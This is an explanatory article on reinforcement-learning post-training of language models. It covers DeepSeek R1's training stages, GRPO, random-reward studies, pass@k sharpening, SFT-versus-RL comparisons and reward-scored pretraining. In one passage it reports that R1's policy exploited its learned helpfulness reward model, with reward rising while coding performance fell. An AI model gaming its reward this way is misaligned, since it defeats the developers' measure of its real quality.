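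For the first SFT stage, R1-Zero generated several solutions to each of several thousand problems, and the team kept those that were correct and readable. Annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational first-person style, mainly to please users. A language model then rewrote more in the same style, and annotators checked the results. Guo and colleagues warn that this lively style is a product of their engineering and may lead users to trust the model too much. The model trained on this data, Dev1, followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but scored 19 points lower on AIME, a drop they attribute to the small dataset.

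The first RL stage used R1-Zero's rule-based rewards and added one for language consistency, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this reward prevented language mixing but slightly reduced coding performance. The first RL stage recovered most of the lost AIME accuracy.

For the second SFT stage, the team used rejection sampling, as Meta had. Dev2 generated several answers to each reasoning prompt, and the team kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. Where no rule could check an answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with a reference answer. Another 200,000 examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and software engineering. The team then fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 Base, rather than Dev2, on the whole set, so the gains from the first RL stage reached the final model only through the answers Dev2 had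 generated, not through its weights.

The 800,000 examples were also enough to train other models without RL. Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.6% on AIME after fine-tuning on them, compared with 47.0% when the same base model was instead trained with more than 10,000 steps of RL.

The last RL stage ran for 1,700 steps. It used rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic throughout, and added general prompts and learned preference rewards only in the final 400 steps. As in InstructGPT, a reward model was trained on comparisons between answers, but DeepSeek-V3 made the comparisons instead of people. It judged each of the 66,000 pairs used to train this helpfulness model four times, with the answers in random order, and the team kept only pairs with a clear difference. A separate safety reward model was trained on answers to 106,000 prompts, each labelled safe or unsafe. The helpfulness model scored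 only the final response, while the safety model also scored the reasoning.

This stage raised the AlpacaEval score by 25.5 points and the AIME score by 1.7. The AlpacaEval gain deserves some caution because one AI model, DeepSeek-V3, supplied the preferences for training and another judged the test. The team collected DeepSeek-V3's judgments using the prompt format of Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark on which R1 also improved sharply.

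Training used the helpfulness model for only 400 steps because the policy exploited it when trained for longer. The supplement shows that the reward rose while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell, the same pattern of over-optimisation that Stiennon and colleagues found in summaries.

### How GRPO scores a group of answers

Both DeepSeek models used group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the policy writes G answers, which receive rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of answer i is

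$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose one answer in 16 is correct and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the correct answer has an advantage of 3.87 and each wrong answer has −0.26. If eight are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer has −1. A correct answer therefore gets more weight when correct answers are rare. If all 16 answers receive the same reward, every reward equals the average and the group gives no direction for improvement.

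The update then resembles PPO's. With ρ_i as the importance weight of answer i, GRPO maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\big)\right]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

R1's first RL stage used a clipping range ε of 10 and a KL coefficient β of 0.001, much looser than InstructGPT's 0.2 and 0.02. The probability of a good answer could grow elevenfold before clipping removed the incentive to raise it further. The team also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the KL penalty slowed changes to the policy without keeping it close to the base model.

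PPO would have needed a value network about as large as the policy, and that network's predictions are especially hard to get right when the model may later discard a mistaken attempt and start again. GRPO replaces those predictions with the group average. This change does not by itself make the policy much better. In DeepSeek's test on mathematics problems, PPO with a common default setting did considerably worse than GRPO but came close after tuning.

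Many versions of GRPO divide each answer's contribution by its length. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens is then penalised a tenth as much per token as one of 100 tokens, which favours long mistakes. Longer answers after RL therefore do not always indicate more careful reasoning. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) credits the work on Dr. GRPO, a variant, with finding and removing this bias.

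### Why sparse rewards depend on pretraining

If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that 16 independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)¹⁶.

| Success rate per answer | Groups with no success | Groups with 16 successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.4% | about 0% |
| 1% | 85.1% | about 0% |
| 10% | 18.5% | about 0% |
| 30% | 0.3% | about 0% |
| 95% | about 0% | 44.0% |

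At a success rate of 0.1%, a batch of 32 questions would contain a useful group only about once every two steps. Drawing more samples helps, but the model would need 693 attempts per question for a 50% chance of at least one success. At a success rate of 30%, nearly every group is useful. Useful groups become rare again when the model almost always succeeds, so the problems need to get harder as the model improves.

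R1-Zero had no SFT stage to raise its success rate, so it depended on what the base model had learned in pretraining. DeepSeek-V3 Base already solved 15.6% of AIME problems. If every problem had that success rate, only about 7% of the groups of sampled answers would contain no correct answer.

DeepSeek's early failures are consistent with this. RL did not meaningfully improve the AIME performance of a 7-billion-parameter model or a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, and both became repetitive as their answers grew longer. RL worked on models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, and Guo and colleagues recommend large models for this kind of research.

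What a model learns before RL also matters, and can apparently make up for some of its lack of parameters. The same team ran about 10,000 RL updates on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, and it reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for its instruction-tuned counterpart.

### Was R1-Zero "pure" reinforcement learning?

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) describes the method as "pure reinforcement learning", and Guo and colleagues use the same phrase. The phrase is accurate for post-training, because R1-Zero saw no example answers between pretraining and RL, but it is misleading about where the reasoning came from.

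DeepSeek-V3 Base was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a lot of mathematics and code. DeepSeek acknowledges in the supplement that this exposed the model to many worked chains of reasoning, which let it generate plausible solutions for RL to select and improve. Some web pages in the training data also contained answers generated by OpenAI models. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add synthetic text, but the base model may still have learned from those answers.

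The Qwen2-Math experiment was partly a response to this concern. Qwen2-Math came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1, the first of the new reasoning models, so its training data could not include o1's output. Its improvement shows that RL does not need such data. The improvement may still depend on ordinary textbook solutions or forum discussions in which people check their work, which are probably in the training data of every mathematically capable base model. R1-Zero is therefore evidence that RL can build on pretraining without an SFT stage. Researchers also dispute whether RL adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

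### Random rewards that raised scores

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the reward contributes beyond the base model by giving rewards at random. Random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards often produced no improvement in Llama 3 or OLMo 2 models.

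The result is surprising because random advantages average zero, so the updates should cancel out over many batches. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping. With a clip ratio of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further. For a token at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, but probabilities can't exceed 1, so clipping never blocks its rise. On average, this would favour what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often solves problems by writing Python-like code that it doesn't run, which is associated with higher accuracy in these models. Under spurious rewards, the share of such answers rose from 65% to over 90%.

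In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed another explanation, that Qwen's training data had included the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly without the full question. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model completed any of the LiveMathBench problems released after Qwen2.5 word for word.

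Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in any training data. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems, random rewards made training unstable with no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly damaged the model. They conclude that spurious rewards help the model retrieve memorised answers. But long arithmetic is a different task from competition mathematics, which may also explain some of the difference in results.

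They also found that the starting scores were too low. Qwen base models did much worse with the official chat template than without it, so part of the apparent gain from RL came from adapting to the template. After training, accuracy roughly matched what the untrained model achieved without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar objection to several RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, by comparing the papers' reported scores with official and standardised results.

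Neither contamination nor clipping seems to explain everything. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, and calculated that the clipping bias is too small to be a useful learning signal. They suggest that the model's strength matters instead, because random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes in a model that is usually right.

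Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested that idea in *Probe with Participation Trophies* on two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from early midtraining. They trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, so the number of rewarded mistakes was the same. The later checkpoint still gained more on synthetic arithmetic problems. When the earlier checkpoint had written the answers, the later one gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6. When the later checkpoint had written them, the average gains were 13.7 and 2.9 points.

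The model could improve without real problems. Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, no run passed 23%. The prompt seems to have led the model to work in a way that the updates could strengthen by chance. A developer would still need correct answers to identify the best run, so this is not a method for training without them.

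*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty rewards, says the cause is still unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. It also says the random-reward gains largely vanished on AIME 2025. There is less dispute over the recommendation in *Spurious Rewards* to test several model families and run random rewards as a control.

DeepSeek removed from its pretraining data about six million mathematical texts that overlapped with test questions, but admits that its filter misses paraphrases and that benchmarks from before 2024 may be contaminated. The 2024 Chinese national high school olympiad is better evidence for the R1-Zero result because it took place after the base model's July 2024 cutoff. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V3. Memorised answers cannot explain that improvement, although the score alone does not separate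 the effect of correct rewards from that of RL in general.

### The share of compute spent on RL

In InstructGPT, reinforcement learning took about 1.6% as much compute as pretraining. DeepSeek's first figures showed an even smaller proportion for post-training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the model to longer texts, and only 5,000 for all post-training. This small amount of post-training was effective partly because DeepSeek-V3 learned some of its reasoning from text written by R1-series models.

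The reasoning models took more GPU time. R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours, the SFT data 5,000 and R1 41,000. The total of 147,000 is about 5% of the GPU-hours used for the base model. The comparison with InstructGPT is rough because its figure is in operations rather than hours, and RL spends much of its time generating text, which tends to use chips less efficiently than pretraining does.

Such totals can also leave out the search for good settings. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates for SFT, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. That took about 37,000 GPU-hours, nearly as many as DeepSeek reports for training R1 after R1-Zero. They say the theory of post-training, especially of RL, is too undeveloped to predict the best settings.

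In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* described laboratories' spending on RL as still generally small compared with pretraining. The firm's later newsletter, *RL Environments and RL for Science*, says that laboratories had turned to scaling RL, and that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same GPT-4o base model. If so, the differences between them come from post-training. Post-training's share of compute has probably risen a lot at some companies. According to Digital Applied (2026), a second-hand source, the code-editor company Cursor disclosed that it used more compute to post-train its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pretrain the base model. Most leading developers publish no comparable breakdown.

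The shift to RL makes feedback sparse, since a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information, however long the answer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* contrasts this shift with the period from GPT-1 to GPT-4, when OpenAI increased pretraining about a millionfold.

### A documented recipe from 2026

*Glasseek* (2026) gives the settings and costs of a much smaller project, which trained the open model Qwen3.5-9B as an agent that answers questions by searching for information. The project used one SFT stage followed by one RL stage.

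| Setting | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of training | 3 passes over the data | 100 steps |
| Batch | 64 packed sequences | 16 prompts, 8 attempts each |
| Peak learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.000001 |
| Hardware and time | 16 GPUs, about 15 hours | 32 GPUs, about 48 hours |
| GPU-hours | about 240 | about 1,536 |

RL took more than six times as many GPU-hours as SFT, although it covered only 12,800 attempts. Each attempt took about seven GPU-minutes because a search agent may need many steps to reach an answer. With only eight attempts per prompt, the success rate at the start of RL matters even more than it did for R1-Zero, and SFT can raise that rate beforehand with just 240 GPU-hours.

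## Reinforcement learning tried at successive points of pretraining

R1-Zero showed that RL can follow pretraining directly, but DeepSeek started from finished base models. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested how early RL can start. They pretrained a small model from scratch and ran RL on checkpoints saved along the way. Their results also bear on the dispute over whether RL adds new abilities.

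### RL from early checkpoints

The model has 1 billion parameters and was trained on 50 billion tokens, about 2.5 times the amount given by the widely used Chinchilla rule for a model of its size. The researchers did their own pretraining so that they would know what was in the training data. About 20% of the text was mathematics, more than in a typical web-scale collection. They compared several training routes from the saved checkpoints, running RL and SFT until the results stopped improving.

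| Route | Training after the checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Direct RL | GRPO, with a reward for the correct final answer and a small one for format |
| SFT | one worked solution per problem |
| SFT-Gold | all available solutions, about 23 per problem |
| SFT then RL | SFT, then GRPO on the same problems |
| Parallel averaging | SFT and RL updates computed side by side and averaged |

After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, direct RL raised accuracy on GSM8K school mathematics problems from about 2% to about 18%. From about 10 billion tokens onward, it beat SFT and matched SFT followed by RL, although it used no worked solutions to these problems for training. Before RL, the checkpoints were tested with eight worked examples in their prompts, which gave them their best scores, so the gain does not come merely from learning the answer format.

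The 18% is a best case. According to the companion blog post, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), the researchers ran four random seeds for the earlier checkpoints and reported the best one. From 4 billion until around 10 billion tokens of pretraining, some runs failed to improve the model at all, depending on the seed. In one failed run, the training reward looked almost the same as in a successful run, but the reward on held-out problems only reached about 10%, all of it from correct formatting.

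RL was weaker on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, where it added 5 to 10 percentage points but never matched SFT. Bansal and colleagues tried a larger model, with 4 billion parameters, pretrained on the same text. It scored higher before and after RL, but RL added no more than it had to the smaller model. When they instead added 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics to the smaller model's pretraining, direct RL matched SFT. The pretraining text therefore mattered more than model size in this experiment, whereas DeepSeek had recommended large models after RL failed on its smaller ones.

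Runs that sampled 5 attempts per problem reached similar accuracy to runs that sampled 64, often with far less compute.

The comparison with SFT reversed when more demonstrations were available. With about 23 solutions per problem, SFT alone beat direct RL when each model had 8 or 32 attempts at a problem, and SFT-Gold followed by RL had the best accuracy on a single attempt. Bansal and colleagues consider one solution per problem more realistic because varied, good solutions are expensive to obtain. But the single-solution comparison gives RL an advantage in variety, since the policy wrote 32 attempts each time a problem came up, while SFT reused the same text. The study therefore shows that RL can beat SFT when demonstrations are scarce, but it doesn't establish that RL is better in general.

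### Sharpening and expansion

The measure in this debate is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and a benchmark score is the average over problems.

Suppose a test has two problems. Before RL, the model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. After RL, the rates are 90% and 0.05%.

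| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 16% | 45% |
| pass@32 | 74% | 51% |
| pass@256 | 99.7% | 56% |

In this pattern, called sharpening, accuracy on a single attempt rises, but pass@k stays the same or falls when k is large. In expansion, pass@k rises at large k too. If RL had instead raised the second problem's success rate from 2% to 10%, pass@32 would have risen from 74% to 98%.

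*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found sharpening in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. RL-trained models did better with a few attempts, but their base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

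With so many attempts, a model might guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems the models could solve. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is also an unlikely explanation for the programming results, because an answer must pass every test.

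They also found that the RL-trained model's answers were among those the base model was most likely to write, though they checked this on only two problems. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the RL-trained model solved. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. In contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k they plotted, which fits the view that demonstrations can introduce solutions the model would not have sampled.

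Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what current RL can achieve. The limit is practical, since any solution would eventually turn up by chance with enough attempts. Sharpening can still be very useful because it makes the model more reliable at producing solutions it can already find. In their tests, pass@1 after RL remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so there was still a lot of room for this kind of improvement.

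Later work has found the same pattern. *What Broke & Why* reports that RL raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) tracked a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model over 13 RL checkpoints and found no change in how the model internally represented reasoning errors, though the study tested this only on school arithmetic.

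Sharpening may not be the whole explanation, however. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that sampling from a base model in a way that makes its likely answers even likelier did not consistently reproduce RL's gain on AIME problems. Changing a few of the base model's token choices produced most of the gain and gave a higher pass@256 than the RL-trained model.

### Does sharpening happen only after SFT?

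Bansal and colleagues argue that sharpening comes from the usual order of training and not from RL itself. In their GSM8K example, SFT raised pass@32 considerably and subsequent RL lowered it slightly. Direct RL from the same checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. They suggest that after SFT the model has already seen solutions to the training problems, so RL mostly refines those, whereas without SFT the model has to find its own.

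This cannot fully explain Yue and colleagues' results, because in their mathematics experiments RL started from pretrained base models with no SFT stage. Their programming and visual experiments started from fine-tuned models. The two groups also measured different ranges of k. Bansal and colleagues stopped at k = 32, and a model can improve at 32 attempts while getting worse at 256.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) provide a further counterexample in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They applied GRPO directly to the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On MATH-500, pass@1 rose from 64.5% to 77.5%, but pass@32 fell from 92.6% to 89.7%. So sharpening can appear without SFT even at k = 32, the value Bansal and colleagues used.

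They attribute this to overtraining. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated success rate is 1/8 and its pass@256 is already almost 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on a few favoured solutions, which can reduce success on other problems. In their runs with standard RL, training from the 5th to the 20th pass over the data raised average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

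During RL, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that RL adds abilities and that the losses hide them. Part of the gain must be luck, though, because a model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and may then succeed at least once in the next 256 attempts.

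In a second, more persuasive experiment, the researchers updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt in a group fails, so the researchers instead gave each wrong attempt a reward of −1, which makes the model's usual mistakes less likely and other answers more likely.

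### What pretraining has to supply

With real models, nobody knows exactly which skills pretraining has already taught. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by generating all the text themselves. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. They then trained the models with RL on problems of different lengths, and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

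On problems of 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, it could also raise pass@128, by up to 42%. The best training problems had 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range, and the base model still solved them occasionally. The researchers call this range the model's "edge of competence". Much easier problems left the model nothing new to learn, and it rarely solved much harder ones, so RL had little to reward.

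These models had no SFT stage either, yet RL only sharpened their performance on familiar problems. But their pretraining text already consisted of worked solutions, so pretraining served the same purpose as SFT in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. Together, these experiments suggest that RL tends to sharpen a model's performance on the kinds of problems it has already been trained on, whichever stage provided that training, and can expand the model's abilities on problems it rarely solves.

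Zhang, Neubig and Yue also tested how much exposure to a new setting a model needs in pretraining. A setting is the story around the arithmetic, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. When simple examples of one setting made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, RL could not teach the model to solve harder problems in that setting. When they made up 1%, it could, even for problems with 20 operations.

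Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, offer a theory of what pretraining must provide. For a data distribution π and a pretrained model π̂, they define the coverage profile as

$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=P_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

This is the share of answers in the data that the model makes at least N times rarer than they should be. A low value is good because it means few of the data's answers are out of reach for someone who can draw about N samples.

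Suppose every answer in the data is correct. Model A gives each one a probability 7.4 times lower than the data does, so it succeeds in about 13.5% of attempts at every problem. Model B is perfect on 80% of problems but gives the correct answers to the rest a probability 22,000 times too low. Both have a KL divergence of 2 from the data, because ln 7.4 and 0.2 × ln 22,000 are both about 2. But for N = 100, the coverage profile is 0 for A and 0.2 for B. With 100 attempts per problem, A solves practically every problem and B only about 80%, so RL on B would have almost no correct answers to reward on a fifth of the problems, even though B is far more accurate than A on a single attempt.

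Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed. For RL methods such as GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary. They also prove that next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage, and that coverage can improve faster than the loss, because the error in the loss can grow with text length while coverage need not depend on length. In their tests on a graph problem, the KL divergence kept falling during training but coverage sometimes got worse, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss is not always the best one for RL.

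The experiments on early checkpoints fit this theory. Bansal and colleagues found that checkpoints with higher pass@k before RL tended to have higher pass@k afterwards. However, *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that models with better scores after SFT could end up considerably worse than weaker ones after identical RL. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the source of the SFT data and the policy's own answers, which RL learns from.

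Midtraining can also raise the success rate before RL. Zhang, Neubig and Yue compared ways of dividing a fixed compute budget between midtraining and RL, counting each RL problem as about 20,000 midtraining tokens. Allocating 20% of the budget to RL gave the best pass@1 on problems of 11 to 14 operations, while allocating 80% worked better on problems of 15 to 20. A combination beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

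### Mixing SFT and RL, or keeping them in sequence

SFT and RL can also run at the same time. In Bansal and colleagues' parallel averaging, each step starts from one set of weights, computes one update from a batch of demonstrations and another from a batch of the model's own attempts, and applies their average. Each kind of update has its own optimiser, which keeps the running statistics that set the step sizes separate. At every checkpoint, parallel averaging gave the highest pass@32 of any method that used one solution per problem. The paper's abstract says that it outperforms the other methods "across metrics", but the results section reports a lower pass@1 than for direct RL or SFT.

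Several papers had reported that methods that mix SFT and RL beat SFT followed by RL. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) traced much of this apparent advantage to two errors in widely used software, which had weakened the SFT models used for comparison.

The larger error was in DeepSpeed, a training library. To save memory, programs often split a batch into smaller parts and add up their gradients before updating the weights. With one memory-saving option switched on, only the first part's gradient reached the optimiser, so a program that split each batch into eight parts would ignore seven of them. The other error was to average the loss within each part and then average the results, without accounting for the parts' different lengths. A token in a part with 100 answer tokens then counted nine times as much as a token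 in a part with 900.

Fixing both errors raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on six benchmarks after SFT from 48.3 to 54.0. The optimiser fix alone raised it to 53.4. Limozin and colleagues then compared corrected training with five mixed methods, all using the same 46,000 problems and DeepSeek-R1 solutions.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, six mathematics tests | Llama 3.1 8B, five mathematics tests |
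|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| SFT then RL | 57.0 | 43.7 |
| Best mixed method | 53.2 | 21.5 |

Lv and colleagues' method, one of the five, switches between demonstrations and RL. Its reported score on AIME 2024 was 33.0%, compared with 33.6% for corrected SFT alone and 40.4% for SFT followed by RL. The method's lead, described earlier, therefore depended on weak baselines.

The difference was much larger for Llama, whose pretraining included less mathematics. After SFT, Llama earned about 60% of the possible reward at the start of RL, while the two mixed methods that Limozin and colleagues retrained started near zero and never exceeded 30%. On Qwen, SFT followed by only 50 steps of RL still beat all the mixed methods on mathematics, with little more than half the compute of whichever retrained method used less. However, one mixed method averaged higher on tests outside mathematics,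 62.5 against 59.9.

The two studies do not really conflict. Bansal and colleagues found that mixing gives the best pass@32, while Limozin and colleagues measured average accuracy on single attempts. Parallel averaging was also weaker on single attempts in Bansal and colleagues' study. The models were very different too, since Bansal and colleagues used partly pretrained ones with 1 billion parameters and Limozin and colleagues used finished ones with 7 and 8 billion. Limozin and colleagues did not test parallel averaging, or mixing after a proper SFT stage, which they say might still help. The DeepSpeed error is unlikely to have affected Bansal and colleagues' SFT results, because they used verl, a library that does not rely on DeepSpeed's optimiser, though early versions of verl did have the smaller averaging error.

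For accuracy on a single attempt, the evidence favours SFT followed by RL, especially when the base model rarely succeeds. Direct RL is a reasonable alternative when pretraining has covered the subject well and demonstrations are scarce. The evidence for mixing comes from one study of a small model and applies mainly when a developer can sample many answers and check them.

### Why on-policy training forgets less

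In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, SFT also lowered average scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points, whether the model trained on one solution per problem or many. Direct RL and parallel averaging left these scores almost unchanged.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) examined this kind of forgetting in *RL's Razor*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for both SFT and RL. At the same accuracy on the new task, the RL models kept more of their earlier abilities. The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model had moved from the original, measured as the KL divergence between the two on the new task's prompts.

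They studied the reason in a small network trained to classify a handwritten digit as odd or even by naming any digit of the same parity. Suppose the network sees a 4 and gives "4" a probability of 0.6, "8" 0.2, "0" 0.01, and the odd digits 0.19 in total. RL rewards every even answer, so it can remove the odd ones and scale up the rest in proportion, which gives a divergence from the original network of −ln 0.81, or 0.21. If the SFT labels happen to use "0" for every even digit, the network must move all its probability to "0", and the divergence is −ln 0.01, or 4.6. Either way the network becomes fully accurate, but SFT with these labels changes it far more.

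Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with right-or-wrong rewards, policy-gradient RL ends at the fully successful policy closest to its starting point, even without a KL penalty. They call this principle RL's razor.

Unlike SFT, RL uses the model's own answers and learns from wrong ones, so researchers tested these two features separately on the science task. Training only on the model's own correct answers, sampled anew as the model changed, preserved earlier abilities about as well as GRPO. Training with a loss that used both right and wrong answers from outside sources caused about as much forgetting as SFT. RL's advantage in preserving earlier abilities therefore came from training on the model's own text rather than from negative examples.

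SFT can also limit forgetting if its data suit the model. In the digit experiment, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL when the researchers chose the labels that required the smallest change. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model matched RL. Divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in the language models.

The learning rate also affects how far a model moves, and Piskorz and colleagues found that it affected forgetting more than the text's authorship did. Bansal and colleagues used a rate 40 times as high for SFT as for RL, so their 4-to-8-point loss may partly reflect larger steps. Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison is stronger on this point because they varied the settings for both methods and compared the best trade-offs.

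InstructGPT is harder to reconcile with Shenfeld and colleagues' rule, because even a very strong KL penalty did not prevent its scores on other tests from falling. Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know why a larger shift on a new task damages old abilities, or whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

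## Human preference scores used during pretraining

In every case so far, the model had done at least some pretraining on ordinary text before a reward affected it, but a reward can also enter at the first step of pretraining, as a score on the text the model reads. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, ran an early systematic test comparing five ways of using such scores. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), published the same month, reports that adding toxicity labels to pretraining text cut the probability of toxic output by 54%, and adding instructions cut it by 61%.

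Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.32 billion tokens. The "human preferences" in their title came from software that stood in for people:

| Task | Scorer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid toxic text | Detoxify, a classifier of toxic comments | minus the probability that a sentence is toxic |
| Avoid personal information | Scrubadub, a detector of names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details | minus the number of details per character |
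| Follow Python's style guide | pycodestyle, a code checker | minus the number of violations per character |

The same programs graded the finished models, so the experiments could not show whether a model was exploiting a scorer's errors. This risk is probably smaller with these methods than with PPO, because they learn from existing text and do not search for new text that scores well.

### One bad sentence under different objectives

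Suppose a blog post has 20 sentences. One is an insult that the classifier rates 90% likely to be toxic, and the others score close to zero.

| Objective | What training maximises | Effect on the insult |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | log-probability of every token | The model learns to write it |
| Filtering | the same, but only for documents with a good enough average score | The whole post disappears, including 19 harmless sentences |
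| Conditional training | the same as standard pretraining, with a good or bad label before each sentence | The model learns to write it after a bad label |
| Unlikelihood | log-probability of good sentences, plus a multiple of log(1 − probability) for each token of bad ones | Each of its words becomes less likely in that context |
| Reward-weighted regression | each sentence's log-probability times exp(reward/β) | The model learns it at reduced strength |

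Filtering removes the post because its average toxicity is 0.045, above the researchers' threshold of 0.00078. They repeated the remaining documents to keep the token budget equal.

Unlikelihood training avoids the runaway effect of giving old wrong answers a reward of −1, because log(1 − p) approaches a ceiling of zero as the probability p falls. But it lowers the probability of every word in a bad sentence, including harmless ones such as "you" and "are".

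Reward-weighted regression uses the same exponential as the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with the training text in place of the reference model. The researchers chose β = 1 for toxicity, so the insult gets e^(−0.9), or 41%, of the weight of a clean sentence, and a sentence that is certainly toxic gets 37%. The fifth method, advantage-weighted regression, first subtracts a predicted reward from the actual one, as PPO does.

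### How conditional training uses a reward

Conditional training puts a label token before each sentence. Its objective for a document with sentences x¹, x² and so on, and labels c¹, c² and so on, is

$$\log \pi_\theta(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \dots)$$

This is ordinary next-token prediction on slightly longer text. The reward only determines which label is attached to each piece of text. It does not multiply the loss, and the model generates nothing during training. To get good text after training, a user starts the prompt with the good label.

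Suppose 5% of the training sentences that continue a given text are bad, and the next word is an insult in 60% of the bad ones and 1% of the good ones. A standard model learns the average probability of an insult, 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 4%. A conditionally trained model learns the two probabilities separately, so when given the good label it predicts an insult with a probability of 1%.

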